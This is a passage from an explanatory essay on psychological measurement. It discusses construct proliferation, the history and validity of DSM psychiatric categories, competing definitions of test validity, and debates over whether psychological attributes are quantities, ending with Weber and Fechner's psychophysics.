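10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 0.81

High reliability may mean little, because a psychologist drafting a questionnaire can raise it by asking the same question in ten slightly different ways.

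Questionnaire items with similar wording can measure different attributes, and items with different wording can measure the same one. "My heart races when I speak in public" is about anxiety, while "My heart races when I climb the stairs" is about fitness. "I have to duck under doorways" and "Shop-bought trousers are too short for me" would both help to measure height. A good language model might handle these cases correctly because many people have written about public speaking, climbing stairs and being tall, but it would help less with a connection that nobody had yet noticed. Hartman therefore recommends using embeddings to suggest which constructs might be the same, then checking those suggestions against data from people.

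The success of the predictions also raises doubts about what questionnaires measure. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, in the 2025 collection *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement*, suggest that it may be language instead of psychological attributes. If a model can predict the correlations before anyone has answered, people may be giving similar answers to two questions because the questions mean similar things. The students who rated strangers and reproduced the five personality factors probably did something similar. Alternatively, words may have acquired related meanings because the traits they describe occur together, in which case the model has learned something about people from the way they write. As with the five factors, records of behaviour could help to distinguish these explanations.

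### Why psychologists keep making new measures

The psychologist Walter Mischel complained in 2008 that psychologists treat other people's theories like toothbrushes, which nobody wants to borrow. Elson and colleagues extend the comparison to constructs and measures. They blame the reluctance partly on researchers who want to promote their own brands, and partly on a literature so large and scattered that a suitable existing measure is hard to find. Bowling and colleagues add that a paper introducing a new construct may collect hundreds or thousands of citations, which help its authors win promotion and raise the journal's standing. A researcher who showed that the construct already existed under another name would have less to gain.

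Some duplication is accidental. Around 2000, separate teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", probably without knowing of one another's work. Experts may also see distinctions that respondents do not. Scales of transformational, servant and ethical leadership have employees rate, respectively, whether a supervisor considers the ethical consequences of decisions, holds employees to high ethical standards, and sets an ethical example, but Bowling and colleagues suspect that most employees simply report whether they think the boss is ethical.

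Even researchers who reuse a measure often change it. They may drop items that seem to lower reliability in their own sample. Elson and colleagues note that this procedure is inconsistent in which items it identifies for removal, and that researchers often don't fully report it. Studies that name the same scale may therefore have used different questions, but the databases would record them as using the same measure.

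Elson and colleagues proposed journal guidelines called SOBER (Standardisation Of BEhavior Research), which would require researchers to show in a separate sample that a new measure is not redundant, justify any change to an existing one, and report every item they used. Bowling and colleagues went further and called for a temporary moratorium on new constructs in their field.

### The case for many measures

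In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) replied that new measures are a normal product of research. A questionnaire written for American adults may need different wording for children or for people in another culture. Researchers also need new measures to test new theories. Psychopathy has many measures because it has several competing theories, and no single measure could represent them all. On this view, most new measures will fail or serve a narrow purpose, while a few good ones will come into wide use. If everyone had to use the same measure, researchers also couldn't find out whether a result depended on it.

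Their best example is general mental ability, which has a great many tests that agree very well. Bowling and colleagues, though generally critical of proliferation, mention personality as another example. Psychologists once studied "dependability", "will to achieve", "prudence" and "self-control" separately, then later grouped them under conscientiousness.

The low rate of reuse is consistent with both sides of this dispute, because Iliescu and colleagues also expect most new measures to disappear. But if good measures were displacing the others, use should gradually concentrate on them, and Anvari and colleagues found no such trend over three decades. Figures for the whole field might hide the trend, however. Ten constructs with one agreed measure each, all used equally often, give a D of 10. Adding ten more such constructs would raise D to 20, even though psychologists still agreed on how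 to measure each one. A fairer test would be to calculate the entropy separately for each construct and check whether it falls as the construct gets older.

A review of 280 depression scales, cited by Fried and Nesse, concluded that most research relied on a few, such as the Hamilton scale and the Beck Depression Inventory. Their wide use apparently does not reflect their quality. Fried and Nesse criticise both for poor agreement between raters, poor retest reliability and poor coverage of depression, and the Hamilton scale was already about half a century old. This counts against the claim by Iliescu and colleagues that researchers tend to abandon poor measures when better ones are available. One likely reason researchers keep using these scales is that results from a better scale would be harder to compare with earlier ones.

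Psychologists know that the general factors of different mental ability batteries agree because they gave several batteries to the same people. No other team has published such a comparison for the thousands of measures that never appeared in a second paper. Competing theories of psychopathy are a good reason to keep several measures, but a high score may then mean something different on each, and calling them all measures of psychopathy invites the jingle fallacy of assuming that they measure the same thing because they share a name.

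### Shared definitions

Both sides favour an open repository of measures, with machine-readable scoring rules and other details. Iliescu and colleagues want an international group of experts to develop a technical standard for it. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using language models to map where constructs overlap and to draft clearer definitions, which experts would then discuss.

In *Knowing What We're Talking About*, Peters and Crutzen (2024) propose that researchers publish a full specification of each construct, with instructions for studying it and a unique identifier. If one team defined life satisfaction as a considered judgement of one's life and another defined it as usually feeling content, the two definitions would have different identifiers. Anyone combining studies could then see which definition each study used, even if they all had "life satisfaction" in the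 title.

Peters and Crutzen's proposed system is decentralised, so no committee has to choose the correct definition first. This is more realistic than Colvin's hope in 1921 that a committee would combine the best tests into one series, but it also means that definitions could multiply as fast as scales have. They connect their proposal with epistemic iteration, and identifiers would at least let researchers see which definition a later study had revised. But somebody would still have to test the competing definitions against each other, and a researcher looking for citations may prefer to publish a new one.

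## Psychiatric diagnosis, where stepwise refinement was the stated plan

Since 1980 psychiatrists have had something close to the committee Colvin wanted for intelligence tests in 1921, which would choose one set of measures for everybody. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the result as the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which it revises every 15 years or so. A diagnosis is a construct because clinicians infer it from what patients say and do, though it is a category rather than a score. The psychiatrists behind the modern manual expected successive revisions to bring its categories closer to the real disorders, so its history shows how epistemic iteration works outside physics.

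### From 20 per cent agreement to written criteria

In 1949 Philip Ash found only about 20 per cent agreement among clinicians about individual diagnoses. Solomon (2022), in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*, explains that this bothered biologically oriented psychiatrists more than psychoanalysts, who made little use of diagnosis. Biologically oriented psychiatrists wanted to use diagnosis to choose among the new drugs and other treatments, as other doctors did, and they could not do so if "schizophrenia" meant different things in different hospitals.

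A group at Washington University in St Louis, including Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and John Feighner, wrote explicit criteria for fourteen diagnoses and published them in 1972. The criteria listed observable behaviour and reported symptoms but left out causes, so psychiatrists with different theories could all apply them. Robert Spitzer built on this work for the manual's third edition, DSM-III (1980), which had 265 categories.

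Boring had defined intelligence as whatever the tests test, but the St Louis group did not define schizophrenia as whatever met their criteria. They treated the criteria as hypotheses that other evidence could correct. In 1970 Robins and Guze listed five kinds of evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, differentiation from other disorders, follow-up of patients, and studies of their families. (In practice they had no laboratory tests to use.)

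Robins and Guze applied this method to patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, some with good prospects of recovery and some with poor. Close relatives of the patients with poor prospects were more likely to have schizophrenia, while relatives of those with good prospects were more likely to have mood disorders. Robins and Guze concluded that the patients with good prospects did not have schizophrenia. Both groups had many exceptions, which they took as a sign that the criteria needed further refinement.

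Chance also influenced the criteria. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2009) describes how certain hallucinations, such as voices that comment on the patient's actions, came to count towards a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Psychiatrists in Heidelberg had emphasised these symptoms, and one of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, took their approach to Britain when he fled the Nazis in 1933. British psychiatrists later included the symptoms in a standard interview. Spitzer read about the interview and adopted the symptoms largely because interviewers could assess them reliably, which is not evidence that they were central to the illness.

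### How well clinicians agree now

The percentage of cases on which two clinicians agree can be misleading, because they will agree on some by chance. Researchers therefore usually report *kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. They agree on 15 of those diagnoses, and they agree that 55 patients are not depressed, so pₒ is 0.70. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the patients. Kappa is then 0.12/0.42, or 0.29, although they agreed about 70 patients in 100.

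Agreement about depression was similarly poor among practising clinicians in the field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, and Darrel Regier and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, compared with 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, and standard questions would probably have raised the figures. Ash's 20 per cent was not a kappa, so comparing it with these figures cannot show how much reliability has improved. But even with written criteria, clinicians clearly still disagreed about some of the most common diagnoses.

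### Five, eight and eleven validators

In 1980 Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatrist who later worked on several revisions of the manual, expanded the list from five kinds of evidence to eight and called them *validators*. His additions included events that precede the illness, response to treatment, and whether patients keep the same diagnosis over time. A validator supports a category when it links the diagnosis to facts about patients that are not part of the criteria. If psychiatrists invented a disorder consisting of insomnia and a fear of dogs, they probably could not use the diagnosis to predict anything about patients' relatives or which drugs would help.

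The committee that oversees changes to DSM-5 listed eleven validators in 2019. It gives high priority to those marked with an asterisk.

| Kind of evidence | Validators |
|---|---|
| From before the illness | Occurrence in families*; social and cultural factors; environmental risks; earlier psychiatric problems |
| From the time of diagnosis | Associated traits of thinking, emotion and personality; biological markers*; other disorders that occur with it; degree or nature of impairment* |
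| From follow-up | Stability of the diagnosis*; course of the illness*; response to treatment* |

Solomon observes that the committee has not said how much more the high-priority validators should count, or why it chose them. This matters when the evidence is mixed. In 1980, Kendler argued from the bulk of the evidence that delusional disorder was distinct from schizophrenia, although antipsychotic drugs help with both and not all the family studies supported the distinction. By 1990 he accepted that the bulk of the evidence might not always decide such questions. For schizotypal personality disorder (roughly, lasting eccentricity and discomfort with other people), for example, family studies supported a narrower definition than patients' symptoms did.

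### Kendler's argument from iteration

Kendler's 2009 essay is the clearest statement of the hope that revision would lead to the right classification. He compared psychiatry to early botany, in which experts each chose one feature as essential, such as fruit or flowers, and produced classifications that agreed poorly. Naturalists did better once they considered many features together. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists had likewise relied on the feature each thought essential. Emil Kraepelin, for example, classified illnesses by their long-term course, but he had no way of knowing whether course mattered most.

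The present categories descend from these choices, so Kendler did not think they were inevitable. He imagined replaying the last ten thousand years a thousand times. He thought people would almost certainly discover the periodic table each time and would identify some forms of diabetes fairly consistently, but he doubted psychiatrists would often arrive at anything like narcissistic personality disorder.

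Kendler thought that iteration could make up for an arbitrary start, as it had with thermometers. He wrote that "as long as every iteration improves on its predecessor, the logic is relentless." For this to work, psychiatrists would have to judge every revision by an agreed set of validators. If rival schools took turns rewriting the manual to suit their theories, it would swing back and forth without progress. Kendler instead expected "wobbly iterations", in which modest shifts in emphasis slow progress without stopping it.

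### Why steady improvement may not be enough

A classification can improve at every revision and still fall far short of the best one. Suppose it scores 5 on some scale of accuracy, the first revision adds 0.5, and each later revision adds half as much as the one before. The score keeps rising, to 5.5, 5.75, 5.875 and so on, but never reaches 6, even if a different classification would score 9.

Revision can also get stuck at a *local best*, where every small change makes things worse although a larger one would help. Suppose the line between depression and anxiety is in the wrong place, and the two definitions together score 6. If psychiatrists change only one definition, some patients will fit both disorders or neither, and the score will drop to 5. Changing both would raise it to 8. A committee that considers one disorder at a time and accepts only improvements will reject each change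 and stay at 6. The DSM committee now considers proposals case by case, because regularly re-evaluating every disorder would be too much work. A proposal could still cover two disorders, but someone would have to see that they needed to change together.

Kendler granted in a footnote that iteration would not fix a radically wrong classification, although the argument was supposed to work from any starting point. Psychiatrists would therefore need to know that their categories were roughly right before they could trust iteration to correct them.

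Even if the starting point is good, it can be unclear what counts as an improvement when validators conflict. Suppose psychiatrists must choose between two definitions of a disorder, A and B, and have scored the evidence for each out of ten.

| Definition | Family evidence | Treatment response | Total if family evidence has weight 0.6 | Total if it has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
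| B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

If family evidence has weight w and treatment response has weight 1 − w, A scores 4 + 4w and B scores 7 − 2w. A scores higher when w is above 0.5, and B scores higher when it is below. More accurate studies could make the scores more certain, but they would not determine w. A geneticist might reasonably prefer A, and a psychiatrist who has to choose a drug might prefer B.

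If committees with different priorities took turns, each could replace the other's definition and call the result an improvement, moving the manual from A to B and back. In this example, shifting a weight from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough to reverse the decision, although Kendler thought modest shifts in emphasis would only slow progress. His argument works when one definition does better on every validator, because the weights then make no difference. Regnault could avoid the problem with thermometers because he had a single test, which was whether instruments of the same type agreed.

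### What the revisions achieved

The revisions since 1980 have made diagnoses more reliable and their criteria more accurate, in Solomon's judgement, but have not converged on a single classification. She gives several kinds of evidence:

- Psychiatrists expected to find few patients whose symptoms fell between two disorders, and so to find natural boundaries. They have not found such gaps.
- Many patients do not fit the criteria for any particular disorder. By one estimate, about half of outpatient diagnoses are in the "other specified" or "unspecified" categories meant for such cases.
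- Genes associated with schizophrenia are also associated with bipolar disorder and autism.
- Most treatments work for several disorders. The same antidepressants modestly help some people with depression, anxiety, social phobia or bulimia.

Patients with the same diagnosis may also share few symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations of symptoms meet this requirement. Two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common.

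Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A drug that helps with both depression and anxiety does not show that they are the same disorder, since aspirin relieves pain from many causes. A gene could also raise the risk of two distinct mental disorders, just as smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease. The missing boundaries and the many unspecified diagnoses are stronger evidence against the current categories. Solomon still thinks that the categories are partly right, but that nobody yet knows which parts.

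People agree far more on using the DSM's categories than on what the categories mean. According to the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), textbooks follow the categories, researchers usually recruit people by DSM diagnosis, and American insurers routinely require a diagnosis before they will pay for care. Schools and courts use the categories too. This wide use makes the manual harder to revise, because changing a definition can affect who gets treatment or extra help at school. Solomon attributes the present difficulties to the manual's success as well as its failures.

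### Starting from something other than diagnoses

Some researchers have stopped trying to improve the existing categories. In 2010 Thomas Insel, the director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, and his colleagues proposed the *Research Domain Criteria* (RDoC). Researchers using this framework study basic functions, such as responses to threat, responses to reward and working memory, in people with various diagnoses or none. They combine evidence from genes, brain circuits, behaviour and people's own reports. A study of threat might include patients with phobias, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and look for differences between patients that do not match their diagnoses.

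RDoC is a research framework that clinicians cannot use to diagnose patients. Researchers who use it don't have to assume that the DSM's categories are right, but they still have to decide which functions are basic and how to measure them. Laboratory tasks that measure responses to threat or reward could have the same problems as tasks that measure self-control.

The *Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* (HiTOP), which Roman Kotov and colleagues published in 2017, is based on correlations among symptoms. It replaces diagnostic categories with dimensions, on which everyone has a higher or lower score, and arranges them in levels like those of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of intelligence. One broad dimension, "internalising", includes narrower factors for distress and fear. Depression and anxiety disorders partly reflect this same broad dimension, which helps explain why a patient can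 have both.

In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab writes that HiTOP's broad dimensions are more stable and more strongly linked to validators than DSM categories are. He thinks the next manual should include HiTOP in an appendix. HiTOP makes better use of the data on symptoms, but it shares the difficulties of factor analysis. For example, a distress factor may summarise symptoms that cause one another, such as insomnia and fatigue, without being their common cause.

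### Coherence, pluralism and usefulness

Kendler later became more cautious than he had been in his 2009 essay. In *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, Kendler (2014) pointed out that psychiatrists once accepted diagnoses such as monomania, neurasthenia and hysteria, and that it would be arrogant to assume that the present ones are final. He remained confident that mental illness in general is real. To explain the difference, he borrowed a comparison from the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, who in 1912 likened classification to pouring a liquid from one set of bottles into another. The liquid stands for mental illness, and the bottles stand for the diagnoses, about which Kendler was less sure.

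Kendler therefore proposed judging a diagnosis by its *coherence*, meaning how well it connects with other established findings about genes, the course of illness, treatment and so on. On this view, schizophrenia becomes more real as it acquires more and stronger connections. The proposal gives researchers something they can check, but it favours established categories. Researchers mostly recruit patients by DSM diagnosis, so those diagnoses will acquire connections that a better but unstudied category could not yet have. Kendler also acknowledged that there may be no single classification that fits every validator best, in which case psychiatrists would again have to choose weights, by deciding which kind of coherence they value most.

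In 2022 he went further and defended instrumentalism, the view that diagnoses are tools to be judged by how well they predict. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy* replies that instrumentalism does not save the claim that disorders are separate entities, because that claim also conflicts with what researchers observe. The introduction to DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision, denies that each category is completely discrete.

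Another possible response is pluralism, which Chang defends in his later book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). Pluralism is the view that scientists often learn more by keeping several systems of knowledge than by insisting on one. In the example above, geneticists could use definition A and clinicians could use definition B, without either group having to accept the other's weights. But A and B would need different names to avoid the jingle fallacy, and an insurer or a court would still have to choose one of them. Accepting pluralism also means giving up the hope that revision will lead to one correct classification.

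Other psychiatrists would make usefulness the goal. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that validity was elusive but that psychiatrists could at least make their categories useful. Allen Frances, who led the work on the fourth edition, thought what mattered most was whether a decision would help or harm patients. Usefulness is easier to check than validity, but different kinds of usefulness can conflict. In Solomon's example, a broad definition of autism lets more children get extra help at school but may confuse research into causes. She recommends keeping validity as a goal while sometimes giving more weight to practical benefits, whereas validators always count for more under the committee's 2021 guide.

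### The next manual

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the manual's future. Its announcement, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), summarises them. The committee behind the papers proposes recording four things about each patient: their circumstances and how well they function, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many disorders. Clinicians could give a broad diagnosis, such as psychosis, when they lack the information for a specific one. The committee also wants to rename the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*.

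In the papers, the committee concedes much of what critics have said. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, it accepts that the present categories do not correspond to natural divisions, and one of its subcommittees writes that only a minority of patients have a classic form of a single disorder. The committee would still keep categories, because clinicians have to make definite choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug.

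The next manual will be mainly online so that the association can update it more often, but KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that there is no strict timetable. Frequent updates would let psychiatrists correct mistakes sooner. They would not by themselves move the manual off a local optimum, and they might make it easier to reverse earlier decisions whenever priorities changed.

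Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that the plans leave open whether the diagnoses are valid. It favours the older approach of looking for agreement among symptoms, genetics, the course of illness and biological markers. Such agreement would be strong evidence for a disorder, but psychiatrists have looked for it since 1970 and have often found that these kinds of evidence conflict.

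Biological markers may add to the conflict over how to group patients. Apart from those for Alzheimer's disease, no marker is yet accurate enough for routine diagnosis. One research consortium used brain recordings, eye movements and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes", which cut across the usual diagnoses. Early evidence suggests that patients with low spontaneous electrical activity in the brain may respond better to the drug clozapine. If further studies confirm this, response to treatment will be a reason to group some patients by brain activity, while the course of their illness may still be a reason to separate schizophrenia from bipolar disorder.

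## Why better measurement did not settle the meaning

Few people dispute that psychological tests have improved. The best intelligence batteries yield almost the same general factor, personality questionnaires give fairly stable scores for years, and both kinds of score predict how people's lives go. Psychologists still disagree about what the scores represent, and critics disagree about why. Some blame how psychologists judge their tests, others blame the attributes or the concepts, and others think it is too early to tell.

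### Three standards of validity

Psychologists have at least three standards of validity. If researchers judge tests by different standards, the same evidence can convince one researcher and not another, and collecting more of it will not resolve their disagreement.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a theory of the lawful relations that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A theory of exam anxiety might predict that anxious pupils sleep badly the night before an exam, do worse under time pressure and improve with practice. A questionnaire on exam anxiety is then valid to the extent that its scores fit these predictions.

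Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden offered a simpler definition of validity in 2004. As Eronen explains, under their definition a test is valid for an attribute if and only if differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. The anxiety questionnaire is valid if being more anxious makes pupils score higher, whether or not anyone has a theory of anxiety.

Michael Kane, who works on educational testing, treats validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular use or interpretation of test scores. A school that uses an anxiety measure to decide which pupils get a quiet exam room needs evidence that high scorers do better in one. That evidence would not justify using the same scores to decide who goes to university.

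A test can pass any one of these standards and fail another.

| Test and use | Scores fit a network of laws | Attribute causes the scores | Evidence supports the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test used to predict school marks, if mutualism is true | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early thermoscope used to tell which of two baths is hotter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vocabulary test used to choose pilots | Yes | Yes | No |

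Early thermoscopes responded to temperature long before anyone knew the laws involving temperature. A vocabulary test may measure vocabulary very well and still be a poor way to choose pilots. Conversely, if mental abilities become correlated because they help each other grow, intelligence scores will still correlate with school marks much as a theory of general ability predicts, even though no general ability caused the scores.

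The three standards arguably don't compete, because one concerns whether a theory is right, another what causes the scores, and the third whether a decision is justified. Psychologists could use a separate word for each and stop arguing. Physicists also agreed on temperature without first agreeing on a definition of validity, so the dispute over that definition can't fully explain why psychologists still disagree about what their tests measure.

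It may matter more that psychologists seldom apply any of the standards. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, cite a review of randomly sampled articles from a leading journal of personality and social psychology. Most of the articles gave no evidence that their constructs were valid, and those that did usually just cited another article. Reliability gets more attention, probably because researchers can calculate it with a standard formula.

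### Whether the attributes are quantities

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks that psychologists skipped an earlier step, which was to check whether the attributes they wanted to measure were quantities. On the traditional view, measuring something means finding how many units it contains. A length of six metres is three times a length of two metres because three two-metre rods laid end to end match it. Only attributes with this additive structure are quantities. Family relationships and grammar, for example, have structure but do not come in amounts.

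Whether intelligence or extraversion is a quantity is an empirical question, and Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argues that psychologists have never seriously tested it. He distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building a test for it. Psychologists went straight to the second. They could have known not to skip the first, because the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions for a quantity in 1901, three years before Spearman's paper on general intelligence (Michell, 2008, *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*).

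Michell calls psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, a pathological science because psychologists did not test whether the attributes they claim to measure are quantitative, and also hid this omission from themselves. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule, and most textbooks adopted a version of this definition. By that definition, a teacher who numbers her pupils alphabetically by surname is measuring them.

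Researchers can't add two people's abilities by laying them end to end, as they can with lengths. But in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory, *additive conjoint measurement*, that lets researchers test for additive structure using only order. Suppose a teacher sorts pupils into three groups with another test, which only has to rank them, and gives every group hard, medium and easy problems. The table shows invented figures for the percentage of each type that each group solves.

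| Ability group | Hard problems | Medium problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Middle | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| High | 50 | 70 | 85 |

If a group's ability and a problem's easiness each contribute some amount, and a larger total always means more problems solved, then two comparisons in the table imply a third:

- The middle group does better on hard problems than the low group does on medium ones (25 against 20), so middle + hard > low + medium.
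- The high group does better on medium problems than the middle group does on easy ones (70 against 65), so high + medium > middle + easy.
- Adding these together, "middle" and "medium" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves high + hard > low + easy.

This is the *double cancellation* condition. The table satisfies it, because 50 is greater than 45. Adding abilities of 0, 3 and 8 to easiness values of 0, 2 and 6 gives nine sums in the same order as the percentages. If the high group had solved only 42 per cent of the hard problems, every row and column would still rise, so the teacher could still rank both pupils and problems. But no abilities and easiness values would give sums in the same order as the percentages.

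A single small table can pass the conjoint measurement test by luck, and the full theory of conjoint measurement has further conditions. Still, psychologists could have used the test on some of the best-known ideas in their field. Michell notes, in a passage Shalizi quotes with approval, that conjoint measurement applies directly to Spearman's theory, in which a score is the sum of a general and a specific ability, and that it shows how the theory could be wrong. Shalizi observes that psychologists have conspicuously failed to follow this up.

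In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede part of Michell's criticism. They accept that classical test theory fits any test, and so rules nothing out, because nobody can carry out the endless repetitions that define a true score. They also agree that researchers too often add up the answers to a questionnaire and declare the total a measurement.

They deny that this is true of *item response theory*, a newer family of models that predict how likely a person is to answer each item correctly. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance P of a right answer depends only on the difference between the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

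ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β

If a person's ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1, the chance of solving the item is 73 per cent, and if it exceeds it by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. The model is additive, like the sums in the example, but it allows for error. Conjoint measurement in its original form allows for none, so people who solve a hard item would have to solve every easier one, and hardly any psychological test meets that requirement.

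Researchers routinely test such models and often reject them. A model could fail because the attribute is not a quantity, the items depend on two attributes, or the curve has the wrong shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that the tests cannot examine the first possibility on its own, but they argue that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time.

They add that an attribute could be a quantity and still fail double cancellation. For example, very intelligent people might look for a complicated answer to one item and so find it harder than a second item, while everyone else finds the first easier. Ability and difficulty would then not simply add up, although more intelligent people might still be more likely to answer each item correctly.

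In his rejoinder, Michell (2004) objected that claims to measure with these models rest on their weakest part, the assumed shape of the error. Without error, answers would show only the order of people and items. The distances between people come from how often they slip and from an assumption about how slips depend on ability. If the true curve differed from the Rasch curve, the step from 73 to 88 per cent might represent more or less ability than the model implies. Michell later argued more generally, in *Thorndike's Credo* (2020), that one cannot derive a scale with equal intervals from order alone.

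Michell's objection is a good reason to doubt statements about amounts, such as that one generation gained twice as much intelligence as the next. It explains less about the dispute over meaning. Thermoscopes only ranked temperatures, and geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, but in neither case is there much doubt about what is being ranked. Conversely, passing double cancellation would show that a test measures a quantity, but not which quantity.

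### Whether the attribute causes the scores

Eronen starts from a weaker requirement than Borsboom and his colleagues do. If a reading measures X, then X must be among its causes, meaning that changing X alone would change the reading. This condition is necessary for validity but does not fully define it, and researchers need not know how X affects the reading.

Eronen's other premise is that most psychological concepts are ambiguous. Patients who complain of impaired concentration, for example, may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the topic. Suppose two patients get the same total on a questionnaire about concentration, one because her mind goes blank and the other because of intrusive thoughts. A treatment that stops intrusive thoughts will lower only the second patient's score. A model with a single latent variable assigns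 both patients the same level of a state that neither of them has. He concludes that the questionnaire does not measure impaired concentration, because other states cause the answers.

Factor analysis can't reliably reveal how many states there are, because different causes can produce the same correlations, as in the rival models of *g*. A strong correlation also doesn't establish causation. Schoolchildren with longer feet tend to know more words, but a child who spends the summer reading will learn new words without the reading making their feet longer.

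Eronen distinguishes *hard* measurement, which is measurement in the physicist's sense, from *soft* measurement, in which people answer questions or solve problems and researchers do not know what causes the results. Psychological tests that measure softly can still be useful. They can be good enough for a particular purpose, such as predicting school marks, and Kane's standard of validity requires only that. To improve them, Eronen recommends that researchers identify which conception of happiness or concentration a questionnaire assumes, check whether that conception suits the purpose, and interview respondents about how they understood the questions.

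The psychologist Jana Uher thinks this concedes too much. In *Statistics is not measurement* (2025), she argues that softening the definition of measurement hides the difference between measuring a property and assigning a value for some purpose. A shopkeeper measures the weight of apples with a scale, which responds to a property of the apples. He does not measure their price, which people set for their own purposes and which can change with supply or tariffs even when the apples are the same. Uher thinks test scores are more like prices, because psychologists give them meaning by comparing people with one another and design the tests to produce useful differences.

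A defender of testing can also question whether an ambiguous concept implies that no attribute causes the scores. Early users of thermometers did not clearly distinguish temperature from the quantity of heat in a body, but temperature still moved the liquid. An unclear concept is a reason to doubt that a single attribute causes the scores, though the doubt is stronger in some cases than in others. Patients' own accounts suggest that impaired concentration is several things, whereas it is much clearer why a child who knows the word "arduous" picks the right definition.

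### Neglected concepts and disputed values

Splitting impaired concentration into three would be the kind of conceptual work that Eronen and Bringmann think psychologists have neglected. Biologists started with the everyday idea of a fish and refined it to mean finned animals that always live in water. They later replaced that category with several others after learning how the animals evolved. Psychologists more often leave an old construct as it is and add another. By 1996 one reviewer had found more than 30 constructs related to people's sense of control, and more have followed.

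The study of memory is an exception. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began experiments on memory in the 1880s, treated it as one thing. Later psychologists separated memory for facts and events from memory that people cannot put into words, such as skills. They then divided the first kind into memory for general knowledge and memory for personal experiences. Psychologists still revise these categories as new evidence comes in.

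Statistics may have made it easier for psychologists to avoid defining their constructs. Eronen and Romeijn (2020), in *Philosophy of science and the formalization of psychological theory*, point out that in a large enough sample, almost any two groups will differ significantly on almost any variable. A psychologist can therefore get publishable results about a construct without saying clearly what it is.

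Research on *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next, has been hard to interpret because psychologists had never clearly defined self-control or checked that their tasks used it up. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the idea, but when many laboratories ran the same experiment in 2016, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. One popular task has people cross out letters according to complicated rules, and in 2019 researchers found no evidence that it affected self-control. If an experiment with that task finds no effect, the theory could be wrong, or the task might not have depleted anyone's self-control.

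Better definitions might not have been enough, however, and Eronen and Bringmann do not blame psychologists alone. Darwin had patterns from fossils, island birds and pigeon breeding that any theory of evolution had to fit, and astronomers had centuries of records of the planets. Psychologists have fewer findings of this kind, such as people's preference for familiar things, and often too few to rule out most ways of dividing up the mind.

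The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that constructs such as well-being contain value judgements, which data cannot settle. Suppose a man leaves a comfortable job to nurse his father. He is tired and often sad, but thinks this is the most worthwhile thing he has ever done. His score falls on a mood questionnaire and rises on one about purpose. Both questionnaires may be reliable and may measure exactly what they ask about, but deciding which one measures well-being requires a judgement about what makes a life go well.

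Researchers can avoid the question by measuring mood and purpose separately and reporting both. This works until someone needs a single figure, for instance to decide which of two policies did more good. Someone must then decide how much weight to give each, as psychiatrists must when validators conflict. Eronen recommends that the people affected take part in such decisions. They might well agree, which would give psychologists a shared meaning for "well-being", but that agreement would depend on a choice that a more accurate questionnaire could not replace.

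### Whether it is too early to tell

Psychology's oldest attempt at measurement offers a more hopeful comparison. In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔR / R = c

Suppose that a person holding 100 grams first notices a difference at 110. The next noticeable steps will then be at 121 grams and about 133. Gustav Fechner, who wanted an exact science of the relation between body and mind, took each *just noticeable difference* as one unit of sensation. If the units are equal and can be added, the intensity of a sensation E grows with the logarithm of the stimulus R, where z is a constant:

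E = z log R

In this example, going from 100 to 200 grams takes a little over seven noticeable steps, and so does going from 200 to 400. Doubling the weight therefore always adds the same amount to the sensation.

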